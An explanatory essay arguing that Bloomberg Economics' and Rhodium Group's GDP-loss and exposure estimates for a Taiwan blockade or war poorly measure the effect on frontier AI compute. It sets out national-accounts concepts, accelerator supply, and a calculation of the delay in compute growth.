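# Why GDP-loss estimates of a Taiwan war poorly measure effects on frontier AI

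## What GDP counts and what frontier AI runs on

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processor chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would reduce world gross domestic product (GDP) by 9.6% in the first year, and that a blockade would reduce it by 5.3%. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade would put more than two trillion dollars of economic activity at risk, which is a measure of exposure rather than GDP loss.

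GDP-loss estimates cover the whole economy, since GDP combines wheat, rents, haircuts and microchips into one annual total. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors, depends on far fewer inputs. The most important are specialised chips, and developers have relied on getting several times more computing power from them each year.

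AI is also still small relative to the world economy. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts capital spending (capex) on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If that spending stopped for a year and nothing else changed, world GDP would fall by only about 1%, but nobody would be adding AI chips. Conversely, a war could take several per cent off world GDP by idling car plants and closing sea lanes while every AI data centre in the United States kept running.

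### GDP and value added

*Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. GDP counts only final products, meaning those that reach their last user rather than going into another product. A finished car counts, but a tyre that the car plant buys does not, because counting both would count the tyre twice. Adding the rubber sold to the tyre plant would count the rubber three times. In 2007, the gross output of all US industries, which includes these intermediate products, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

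GDP avoids double counting by adding up each industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus the cost of the inputs it bought.

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) uses round numbers in which Nvidia sells one for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000, mostly to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips. If Nvidia bought nothing else, its value added would be $30,000. The suppliers' value added is $10,000 minus what they spent on materials, and the firms that sold them the materials account for the rest. These amounts add up to $40,000, the price the data-centre owner paid. Statisticians count a business's purchase of long-lived equipment as investment, so they treat the accelerator as a final product and include its whole price in world GDP. For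 a single country they also subtract imports, so US GDP excludes the foreign-made part of the accelerator.

GDP measures what people produce during the year, not changes in the value of what they already own. BEA excludes capital gains and losses, as well as the destruction of existing assets in a disaster. If a missile destroyed a chip plant, GDP would fall because the plant stopped making chips, but the loss of the building and machines would not itself be counted. GDP also values output at current prices, so a million dollars of accelerators adds the same amount as a million dollars of restaurant meals, regardless of how the accelerators are later used.

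### Compute and the parts of an accelerator

Compute is the computing capacity available to AI developers for training, experiments and inference. Training fits a model's internal numbers to large amounts of data. Experiments are trial runs, mostly smaller, that researchers use to find out which ideas work before they commit to a big training run. Inference means running a finished model to answer users.

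The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only around 10% going to the final runs behind released models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12% and 23%. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation could differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

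A developer that lost some of its compute could probably protect one large training run by cutting experiments, or by serving fewer users and giving up revenue. The harm from cutting experiments might only show up a model generation later.

An accelerator has three main parts, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks separately:

- The leading-edge logic die does the arithmetic. "Leading-edge" refers to the most advanced manufacturing processes, and sources draw the line in different places; for AI chips Epoch counts TSMC's 3 to 5 nanometre processes.
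- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.
- Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory stacks into one working unit. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

A shortage of any one part holds up the finished accelerator. Designs differ in how much memory, packaging and logic they need, so one cannot tell from a count of finished chips which part is scarce. TSMC does nearly all of the leading-edge fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, while two of the three main memory makers are South Korean, so a conflict could disrupt the supply of some parts more than others.

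Buyers also cannot easily switch chip suppliers. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) contrasts chips with oil and gas, which buyers can store or replace more readily. A company that changes its source of chips has to alter its software design and certification, which can take a long time.

Because accelerators vary so much in computing power, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on published specifications, and actual performance can differ.

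### Installed stock and new supply

The installed stock is the accelerators already running, and new supply is the accelerators manufacturers deliver in a given period. A blockade would cut new supply but leave most of the installed stock intact, at least where it is far from the fighting.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if the lag from sale to use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. If sales had stopped then, installing the chips already sold would still have increased running compute by about 25% on the shorter lag, or 67% on the longer one. That increase may be less secure than it appears, because sellers can book a sale when chips reach a server maker, before they reach a data centre.

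A model trained next year will run on both older and newer chips. OpenAI mostly rents its compute on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that those chips stay in its fleet for years while newer ones join them. But the newer chips soon provide most of the computing power. OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so even if OpenAI retired no chips, the ones it had at the start of 2025 made up less than a quarter of its compute by the end of the year.

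The world's stock of compute follows the same pattern to a lesser degree. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the compute that existed at the end of the year had been added during it. Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. The stock is still growing far faster than almost anything else in the national accounts.

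AI developers have come to depend on that growth. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A year without new machines would leave an ordinary factory's output roughly unchanged, but a frontier developer would miss a threefold or fourfold increase in compute that it had planned on.

### Quarantine, blockade and war

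A quarantine of Taiwan would affect chip exports quite differently from a blockade, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Bonny Lin, Brian Hart and colleagues at CSIS, a Washington policy institute, define a quarantine as a law enforcement-led operation to control sea or air traffic in a specific area. In their milder scenario, China announces new customs rules, its coast guard boards ships that ignore them, and the operation begins to wind down after about a week. China's aim is to make shipping companies accept its authority, not to seal off the island, so chips could well keep leaving.

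A blockade is a military campaign to sharply cut traffic into Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario is a severe version in which the world loses access to Taiwan's chip production, though the United States and China do not go to war. Other versions are more violent. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* reports a 2023 survey in which American and Taiwanese experts thought a "highly kinetic" blockade, one with heavy use of force, slightly more likely within five years than an invasion. The level of violence matters for recovery because plants that survive a blockade intact can restart within months, while damaged ones may not.

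In the war scenario, China invades Taiwan and the United States fights. Bloomberg Economics assumes that the conflict stays within the Asia-Pacific, that neither power strikes the other's homeland and that neither uses nuclear weapons, so American data centres survive in this scenario. To make the scenarios comparable, it assumes that the blockade and the war each last a year, though it judges that a blockade would probably end much sooner and that a war of a few months is plausible.

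### Yardsticks for AI

Three quantities measure a war's effect on AI, as the percentage of GDP lost measures its effect on the economy: the number of accelerators manufacturers deliver, the total compute available to the leading developers, and the delay in months. The delay is how much later developers reach a given level of compute or capability than they would have without the conflict.

Compute deliveries, the stock of compute and the length of the delay move together but not in proportion. Suppose the stock would have tripled over a year, as it did in 2025. If it starts at 1, the year's deliveries are 2 and it ends at 3. If a conflict halves deliveries, the stock ends at 2, a third below trend. Without the conflict, it would have reached 2 after ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 of a year, or about seven and a half months, so the world is about four and a half months behind.

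| Cut in the year's deliveries | Compute at year's end, against trend | Delay at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −17% | 2.0 months |
| 50% | −33% | 4.4 months |
| 75% | −50% | 7.6 months |
| 100% | −67% | 12 months |

For a growth factor *g* and a cut *c* in deliveries, the delay in months is $12\left(1-\frac{\ln(1+(1-c)(g-1))}{\ln g}\right)$. The delay is not very sensitive to the growth rate. With *g* at 2.5, halving deliveries causes a delay of 4.7 months. The calculation leaves out chips awaiting installation, which would postpone the effect. It also covers only one year, so the delay would be longer if plants took another year to recover.

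The leading developers' compute need not follow the world total. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 range from about 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and Google DeepMind in between. The five together have about 6.1 million, a little under two fifths of the running stock if the installation lag is one quarter and about half if it is two. Others hold the rest, so the leaders could rent or buy a good deal more even if no new chips arrived.

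A delay in compute is only a rough guide to the resulting delay in capability. A better model does not always need a bigger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* discusses. Scarcity can also push researchers towards more efficient methods, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that testing whether a method works at scale often takes a lot of compute. It is hard to say how far these effects offset each other.

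The discussion so far concerns the absolute pace of AI, but a conflict could move the relative position of the United States and China in a different direction. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If the United States received no new accelerators for a year while Chinese plants doubled China's stock, the American lead would shrink to less than four to one, even though total compute would barely grow. If Chinese production stalled as well, neither country's stock would grow and the ratio would hold. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to reduce production in China through export controls, disrupted shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging.

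Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate comes from tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so it covers cars and appliances as well as data centres. A country can be more exposed by this measure and still lose less AI compute.

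## What Bloomberg Economics and Rhodium Group estimated, and how

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics described five ways relations across the Taiwan Strait could develop over the next five years. The two worst are a US–China war and a full blockade. The other three are a further rise in tension, a continuation of the present standoff, and a lasting peace between Taipei and Beijing. Bloomberg thinks a rise in tension is the most likely and puts its first-year cost at 0.2% of world GDP. It gives the two worst scenarios a low probability, at least for now. Its figures of 9.6% for war and 5.3% for a blockade estimate the loss if each happened and are not weighted by how likely it is.

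The two figures combine the damage from missing chips, lost trade and turmoil in financial markets. Missing chips account for most of the loss in a blockade and are the part of the calculation most directly relevant to AI.

### From missing chips to lost output

The calculation starts with global chipmaking capacity in 2024. Bloomberg Economics takes its data from its sister group Bloomberg Intelligence and from research by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body. On these data, losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62% and its supply of less advanced chips by 31%. In a war, China would also stop exporting chips, removing another 32% of the world's capacity for older types. Export controls, blocked shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging would then slow many of the plants still running.

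Bloomberg next picks out the industries that put chips into their products. There are five: computers, electronics and optical products; electrical equipment; machinery; motor vehicles; and other transport equipment, such as aircraft. The industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. (The blockade estimate is also 5.3%, but that is a coincidence.)

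The most important assumption is that output in these industries falls in proportion to the supply of chips, so $\Delta Y/Y = \Delta C/C$, where *Y* is an industry's normal output and *C* is the number of chips it normally gets. In a blockade, makers of smartphones and other advanced electronics lose 60% of their output, and industries that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics, lose 30%. In a war, the cuts outside China are 75% and 65%. The shortfall for Chinese industry is smaller, at 30%, because it can use the chips that China no longer exports.

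Supply-chain specialists call a part that can stop a whole production line a "golden screw", and Bloomberg uses the term for its assumption. The assumption can overstate losses because it leaves no room for manufacturers to live off stockpiles, redesign their products or save scarce chips for the most valuable ones. It can also understate them. If a car needs ten different chips and one comes only from Taiwan, the proportional rule cuts the car maker's output by a tenth when that supply stops, but the company could not finish a single car. Bloomberg covers this possibility with an extreme case in which every chip-dependent industry stops completely, which raises the cost of a war above 15% of world GDP.

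When one industry produces less, it also orders less from its suppliers. Bloomberg traces these lost orders through input-output tables. If car makers bought a fifth of a country's steel and then cut production by 30%, steel makers would lose 6% of their sales, and the mines and power stations that supply them would lose some of theirs. This method follows orders back to suppliers, so it doesn't capture what happens to customers, such as a company that planned to train a model on servers that never arrived. That company's loss might not appear in GDP until much later, if it ever does.

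If chip shortages cut output by 30% to 60% in industries that produce 5.3% of the world's value added, the direct loss would be roughly 1.6% to 3.2% of world GDP. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost 5.3% of world GDP, so at least two percentage points of that loss come from the later steps, which add effects on suppliers, trade and financial markets.

A single percentage for all advanced electronics, which include AI accelerators, phones, laptops and cameras, hides large differences between products. The Bloomberg report also estimates that a war could cut Apple's iPhone sales by more than 90% and world smartphone sales by as much as 80% once sellers have run down their stock. The PC market would lose only 30% to 40% of its revenue, because Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors and might fill some of the gap. Accelerators are more like iPhones than PCs, since TSMC makes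 nearly all of their logic dies in Taiwan. The 75% average could therefore considerably understate the cut in accelerator deliveries.

The industry data are also from 2022, before most of the growth in AI computing. Accelerators made up a far smaller share of the electronics industry then than they do now, so a calculation based on that year's input-output tables would show little effect from even a total halt in accelerator production.

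### Trade, ports and markets

In the war scenario, Bloomberg Economics assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops. US allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China retaliates in proportion. In the blockade scenario, the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and the allies put 25% tariffs on Chinese goods. Bloomberg counts the European Union, the European Free Trade Association, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the United Kingdom as allies.

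The tariffs stand in for all other economic weapons, including financial sanctions, export bans and limits on investment. This is a reasonable shortcut for estimating total trade, but it works less well for AI. Unlike a tariff, which raises the price of goods across the board, an export ban can block one particular chip or machine. A ban on a few kinds of chip-making equipment could hold back AI in the targeted country for years while hardly changing its total imports.

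Bloomberg models disrupted shipping only in the war scenario, where it reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. To work out which goods would no longer get through, it uses a model of world shipping that Verschuur, Koks and Hall published in 2022. The model covers about 200 countries and regions, 11 industries and 1,380 ports. It estimates how much of each trade flow, such as one country's machinery exports to another, normally passes through each port.

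To avoid double counting, Bloomberg compares the loss from missing chips with the loss from disrupted trade in each industry and counts only the larger. A car that is never built for lack of chips, for example, can't also be held up at a port. If the chip shortage alone would cut an industry's output by 65% and the loss of export markets alone would cut it by 20%, Bloomberg would count a 65% loss. As a result, closed ports and tariffs add to the total mainly in industries that use few chips, such as clothing.

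Bloomberg models the shock to financial markets as a rise in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next month. The rise is five standard deviations in a war and two in a blockade, where a standard deviation measures how much the index usually varies. Bloomberg then estimates the effect on each country's output with a Bayesian global vector autoregression, a statistical model that links the economies of many countries and uses past data to estimate how a shock in one spreads to the others.

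A jump of five standard deviations is about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That seems low for a war between the world's two largest economies that also shuts down most advanced chip production. Bloomberg acknowledges that the shock could be larger than it modeled, because share prices depend heavily on optimism about AI.

### Losses by country

The table gives the fall in GDP over the first year in the February 2026 estimates.

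| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. It also estimates GDP losses of 14.7% for Japan, 10.9% for the European Union, 8% for India and 6.1% for the United Kingdom. The 40% loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on what other economies have lost in modern wars, not a result of the model.

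The countries with the largest losses are mostly not the ones where frontier AI developers run their chips. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where GDP falls by about two thirds as much as world GDP in percentage terms. South Korea's percentage loss is more than three times that of the United States, but South Korea matters to AI mainly because it makes memory chips, and a fall in its GDP would also reflect idle shipyards and car plants. The world average is a sound measure of lost world output, much of which has little to do with AI.

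### Why a war costs more than a blockade

Bloomberg's two scenarios make different assumptions about chips, trade, ports and markets, all of which move together from one scenario to the other:

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of industries that use older chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| US–China trade | 50% tariffs | Stops |
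| Tariffs between US allies and China | 25% | 50% |
| Asian ports | Not part of the scenario | Reduced capacity |
| Jump in the VIX | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |

The loss of world GDP is about 1.8 times as large in a war as in a blockade, but the cut in advanced electronics, the category that includes AI accelerators, is only 1.25 times as large. The world loses all of Taiwan's chips in both scenarios, so a blockade alone causes most of the damage to leading-edge production.

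Some of the extra GDP loss comes from older chips. Once China stops exporting them, the cut in the output of cars and home electronics outside China more than doubles. This can account for only part of the 4.3-point gap between the two scenarios. The chip-using industries produce 5.3% of the world's value added, so even if all of them lost another 35% of their output, the direct loss would be less than 2% of world GDP. Lost orders for suppliers would explain some more of the gap, and the rest comes from trade, shipping and finance.

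Bloomberg gave this explanation for a similar gap in an earlier edition of the study, from January 2024, which the Connecticut newspaper The Day reprinted as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. According to that edition, a blockade costs less than a war because tariffs, disruption to Asian shipping and the effects on financial markets are all smaller, even though the world still loses access to all of Taiwan's chips.

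Al Jazeera's *صراع تايوان.. التهديد الاقتصادي الخفي الذي يواجه الهند*, an Arabic summary of a later Bloomberg analysis, puts India's first-year loss in a war at 6.8% of GDP. Chip shortages and Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, threaten activity worth about 3.3% of GDP. Disrupted shipping puts exports worth 2.6% at risk, especially textiles and consumer goods, and nervous investors account for another 0.8%. So about half of India's loss comes from causes other than chips and rare earths. India is not typical, since it exports a lot of textiles and makes relatively few electronics, but every economy that trades by sea through East Asia would suffer some losses of the same kind.

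The effect on AI would differ much less between the two scenarios than the loss of GDP would. Suppose deliveries of accelerators fell by the same percentages as advanced electronics in Bloomberg's model, and the world's compute would otherwise have tripled over the year. The 60% cut in a blockade would leave compute 5.6 months behind at the end of the year, and the 75% cut in a war would leave it 7.6 months behind. The delay would be about a third longer in a war, while the loss of GDP would be about four fifths greater.

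The contrast is sharper if every accelerator needs at least one part that only Taiwan can supply. Deliveries would then stop in both a blockade and a war, and either would cause a twelve-month delay by the end of the first year. Someone judging by GDP would conclude that a blockade was a little over half as bad for AI as a war, though the two would be equally bad in that year. A war could still do more harm to AI eventually, since damaged chip plants would take longer to recover, but most of that extra harm would come after the first year, which is all that either GDP figure covers.

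### How the estimates have changed

Bloomberg has revised its estimates at least twice since January 2024. The table shows the first-year loss of GDP in each edition.

| Edition | World, war | United States, war | China, war | World, blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10.2% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 5.3% |
| June 2026 | Over 8% | 7.3% | 8.6% | – |

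The 2024 edition in The Day used industry data from 2018 rather than 2022. It estimated the effects of trade barriers with the World Trade Organization's Global Trade Model, a computable general equilibrium model that simulates how prices, production and trade adjust until supply matches demand in every market. In 2026 Bloomberg instead estimated how much each industry's production would fall when exports fell. Both editions used the same method for financial markets and assumed that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips.

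The assumptions about chips changed too. For a blockade, both editions cut the output of advanced electronics by 60%, but the 2024 edition cut the output of industries using older chips by 35%, compared with 30% in the later one. For a war, the 2024 edition's cuts were 85% and 62%, because Bloomberg assumed that the world would also lose most of South Korea's production of advanced chips, as well as older chips from China, Japan and South Korea. The extreme case, in which all chip-using industries stop, reduced world GDP by 14%.

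China's estimated GDP loss in a war fell from 16.7% to 11% between the two editions. One likely reason is that the 2026 edition accounts for the chips China would keep at home by banning exports.

The world totals barely changed between the two estimates, but this is only weak evidence that the approach is right, because the same organisation produced both using largely the same approach. Bloomberg said in 2024 that its results depended significantly on its scenario assumptions and had a wide range of uncertainty. A shorter conflict, or one that disrupted chips and trade less, would cost less.

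A change that matters for AI can also barely show in the GDP totals. Between 2024 and February 2026, Bloomberg reduced the cut to advanced electronics in its war scenario from 85% to 75%. If accelerator deliveries followed those figures, the delay at the end of the first year would shrink from 9.1 months to 7.6. The estimated loss of US GDP went from 6.7% to 6.6%.

The June 2026 figures come from news articles that give results but little about the method. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026), by a Bloomberg journalist, reports that a war would reduce world GDP by more than 8% and cost the European Union about $2 trillion in the first year. Germany would lose about 14% of its GDP, Italy 8.8%, Spain 7% and France 6.5%. *牽一髮動全身！「台灣問題」衝擊全球經濟 若開戰歐盟恐損2兆美元* (聯合新聞網), from Taiwan's United Daily News, gives more country figures, including losses of 16.7% for Vietnam and 16.1%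 for South Korea, down from an estimate of 23% for South Korea four months earlier.

It is unclear why the estimated loss fell for the world but rose for the United States. The newer estimates seem to include Chinese limits on rare earths, which the February report left out. Leonard attributes Germany's large loss partly to its factories' dependence on rare earths, and the 3.3% estimate for India also includes the limits. Including them could explain some of the US increase. The two changes don't show whether Bloomberg had become more or less pessimistic about the supply of AI chips.

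The headline loss estimate has hardly changed in dollars. It was around $10 trillion in 2024, $10.6 trillion in February 2026 and, according to Al Jazeera, about $10 trillion in the latest version. Because the world economy has grown, the same dollar loss is now a smaller percentage of GDP.

### What Bloomberg leaves out

According to the February 2026 report, two things could make the loss in the United States larger than its estimate of 6.6%. First, China could cut off exports of critical minerals and products made from them, such as magnets, and Bloomberg Economics expects it would do so immediately. Second, the stock market could crash while investment slumps, since American share prices and capital spending both depend heavily on optimism about AI. That optimism might not last with Taiwan's chip plants out of action.

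So Bloomberg's estimate leaves out the effect on GDP most closely tied to AI. Capital spending on AI is almost 1% of world output, so a complete halt would directly reduce world GDP by at most about 1%. Some of that loss is already in the estimate, because the lost electronics output includes accelerators that nobody could make. The indirect effects of a crash could be larger, as shareholders who felt poorer would spend less and companies outside AI would cancel projects.

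Suppose the slump simply added one percentage point to the world's loss in a war, raising it from 9.6% to 10.6% of GDP. That is about the difference between two editions of the same study. But the same slump would mean that AI developers had stopped building data centres, when they would otherwise want to buy every accelerator they could get. This could turn a delay of a few months into one of several years.

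The estimates also give little information about timing. Bloomberg expects a blockade to exhaust chip stocks within weeks and slow production lines around the world. GDP would therefore start to fall almost at once, but AI developers would notice the shortage only when the machines they had planned to use next did not arrive. Once chip plants restarted after the blockade, factories could begin to make up lost production, but AI developers would still lack the compute that a year of deliveries would have given them.

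Other omissions could make the estimated GDP loss too high or too low. The Chinese government would probably spend more on defence during a war, which would support GDP without making anyone better off. Companies might have stockpiled more chips than Bloomberg expects. The war could also spread beyond the Asia-Pacific, which would matter more for AI than the other omissions because it could put American data centres at risk.

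### How Rhodium reached two trillion dollars

Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, from 2022, estimates how much economic activity would be exposed on the day a Chinese blockade halted all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world. The scenario assumes no sanctions or wider war. The report does not try to predict how long the blockade would last or how companies and governments would react.

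Most of the total is $1.6 trillion in annual revenue of companies that rely on Taiwanese chips. Rhodium took industry revenues from market research firms and assumed that the share at risk equals the share of chips that come from TSMC. By some estimates, TSMC makes 70% of the world's smartphone chipsets, so a company that sold $100 billion of phones a year and bought a typical mix of chips would have $70 billion of revenue at risk. The share would be lower for cars, since TSMC makes about 35% of automotive microcontrollers, the chips that control functions such as brakes and windows. Bloomberg also assumes proportional losses, but in output instead of revenue.

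Another $565 billion comes from the rest of Taiwan's trade. Taiwan imported and exported $922 billion of goods and services in 2021, but that figure counts some value more than once, because Taiwanese companies import parts and then export them in finished goods. Rhodium therefore used data on value added in trade. It found that other countries added $373 billion of value to what they sold to Taiwan, and Taiwan added $192 billion to what it sold to them. Rhodium left out electronics, computers and motor vehicles because the revenue figure already covers them.

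The last $270 billion is trade between China and the rest of the world. Banks provide $6.5 trillion to $8 trillion of short-term credit a year to cover goods in transit, and this credit supports as much as a third of world trade. The collapse of trade credit caused almost a fifth of the fall in trade during the 2008–09 financial crisis. Rhodium Group expected credit for trade with China to become at least as scarce in a blockade, because banks would fear sanctions.

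The three amounts total just over $2.4 trillion, which Rhodium Group describes as "well over two trillion dollars" and as a minimum. It warns that second-order effects would probably add trillions more, as businesses such as delivery firms and online shops ran short of equipment containing Taiwanese chips. Rhodium also discusses the more than $1 trillion of Chinese shares and bonds that foreigners hold, whose price could collapse. These are holdings rather than yearly activity, and a fall in their price would not count in GDP.

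Rhodium says it does not estimate GDP losses. Its total adds company revenue, value added and ordinary trade flows, which are different kinds of quantity. Revenue can also count the same value twice when one company in the total supplies another. The amounts are annual rates, so a one-month blockade would expose about $200 billion of activity. Some of that would only be delayed, since people who could not buy a car in March might buy one in June.

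Rhodium's total is much smaller than Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade, which is 5.3% of world GDP, or nearly $6 trillion at the value Bloomberg uses for the world economy. This is partly because Rhodium counts only the activity directly exposed and uses conservative assumptions, while Bloomberg also includes tariffs and the damage to suppliers and financial markets. The world economy was also smaller in 2022.

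Rhodium's total is more out of date than Bloomberg's as a guide to AI. Rhodium's note mainly discusses electronics, cars and computing as they were before AI companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Its figure for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, 92%, comes from an April 2021 industry report, whereas Bloomberg's 62% is based on production capacity in 2024. The note mentions that TSMC dominates production of the chips used in high-end graphics processors for PCs and servers, but it gives no separate figure for AI. Even an up-to-date figure for AI would measure how much money Nvidia and its customers could lose in a year, not how far AI developers would fall behind their plans.

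### The purpose of the estimates

Bloomberg and Rhodium wanted to show governments and companies how much the whole economy had at stake, and their estimates are well suited to that. Bloomberg argued in the 2024 edition, reprinted in The Day, that a $10 trillion cost gives Beijing, Washington and Taipei a strong reason to avoid a war. For that argument, it makes sense to count everything the three governments would lose. Chatham House uses Bloomberg's figures to argue that Europe should prepare for a Taiwan crisis, which it says would do far more damage than disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A German finance minister planning for a deep recession would need an estimate of German GDP, not of accelerator deliveries.

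Rhodium Group wanted to encourage contingency planning, and a deliberately low estimate of what is exposed may be more persuasive for that purpose than an uncertain GDP forecast. In later work with the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, Rhodium Group analysts studied what a failed attack would cost China's economy. They considered a quarantine lasting several weeks and a war lasting several months, and how the costs might affect Xi Jinping's willingness to use force.

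The estimates tend to lose their qualifications when others repeat them. *Taiwan, la guerra da 2 mila miliardi che paralizzerebbe il mondo*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama, quotes Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, as saying that Rhodium estimated the economic losses from a conflict could reach two trillion dollars. Rhodium had estimated exposure, not losses, and called the figure a minimum. The article also warns that a war would slow AI development for many years, a claim that neither Rhodium's total nor Bloomberg's percentages can support or refute.

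## How national accounts and production theory treat a missing chip

The United States could lose most of its new AI chips with little immediate change in its measured GDP. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending:

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M$$

*C* is consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. The first three include spending on foreign goods, so subtracting imports leaves only what the country produced.

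If American companies plan to import $100 billion of accelerators and a blockade stops all of them, US investment and imports both fall by $100 billion. US GDP therefore doesn't change, even though the companies don't get the compute. The loss appears in the GDP of Taiwan, South Korea and the other countries that make the parts and assemble the servers, and comes to about 0.1% of world GDP.

This example is slightly oversimplified, because part of an imported accelerator's value is American. The price of a finished server imported from Mexico or Vietnam already includes Nvidia's margin, so an American export of chip design must be recorded in the accounts to offset that margin.

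If Nvidia keeps $30,000 of each accelerator's $40,000 price, as in Epoch AI's round numbers, complete national accounts would show the missing $100 billion of imports reducing US GDP by up to $75 billion. But Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that official statistics may not capture all the income American companies earn on hardware made abroad. If so, they would also understate the loss of that income.

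Companies with no chips to install would also put off building data centres, which would lower GDP because most of that work is domestic. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that imports make up about 90% of data-centre spending on computers but only about 10% of spending on construction. But companies might spend some of the unused money on American products, which would raise GDP.

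### How much AI spending adds to US growth

Economists have disagreed since 2025 about how much AI investment adds to American growth once they subtract imports. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of that year. Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy replied that much of the equipment was imported. After subtracting imports, they found that technology investment accounted for only about a fifth of GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025.

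The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers have to infer its contribution from broader categories. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributes anything above it to AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up growth in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. It scales the import figure down using the share of capital goods in trade, because some imported computers go to households rather than data centres.

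Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Fed economists' results for two quarters. TMGM's *US GDP* quotes a separate estimate by the bank TD Securities for one of those quarters. The table shows AI's contribution to annualised GDP growth in percentage points.

| Quarter | Estimate | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 1 | Almost 0.3 |
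| Q4 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Q4 2025 | TD Securities | 0.7 | About −0.6 |
| Q1 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.73 |

TD Securities' negative figure is odd, because an imported server that a company installs should add as much to investment as to imports, for a net effect on GDP of zero. The most likely explanation is that TD Securities counted imported semiconductors as well as computers, while the investment figures missed some of the matching purchases. For instance, chips in a warehouse count as inventories rather than fixed investment, and statisticians may treat others as parts that a business has used up.

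Goldman Sachs also thinks the investment statistics undercount semiconductors. According to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, it expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027 if it counts semiconductors, but only 0.2 points if it does not. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that US GDP would be about 0.4% higher if the official data fully counted capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

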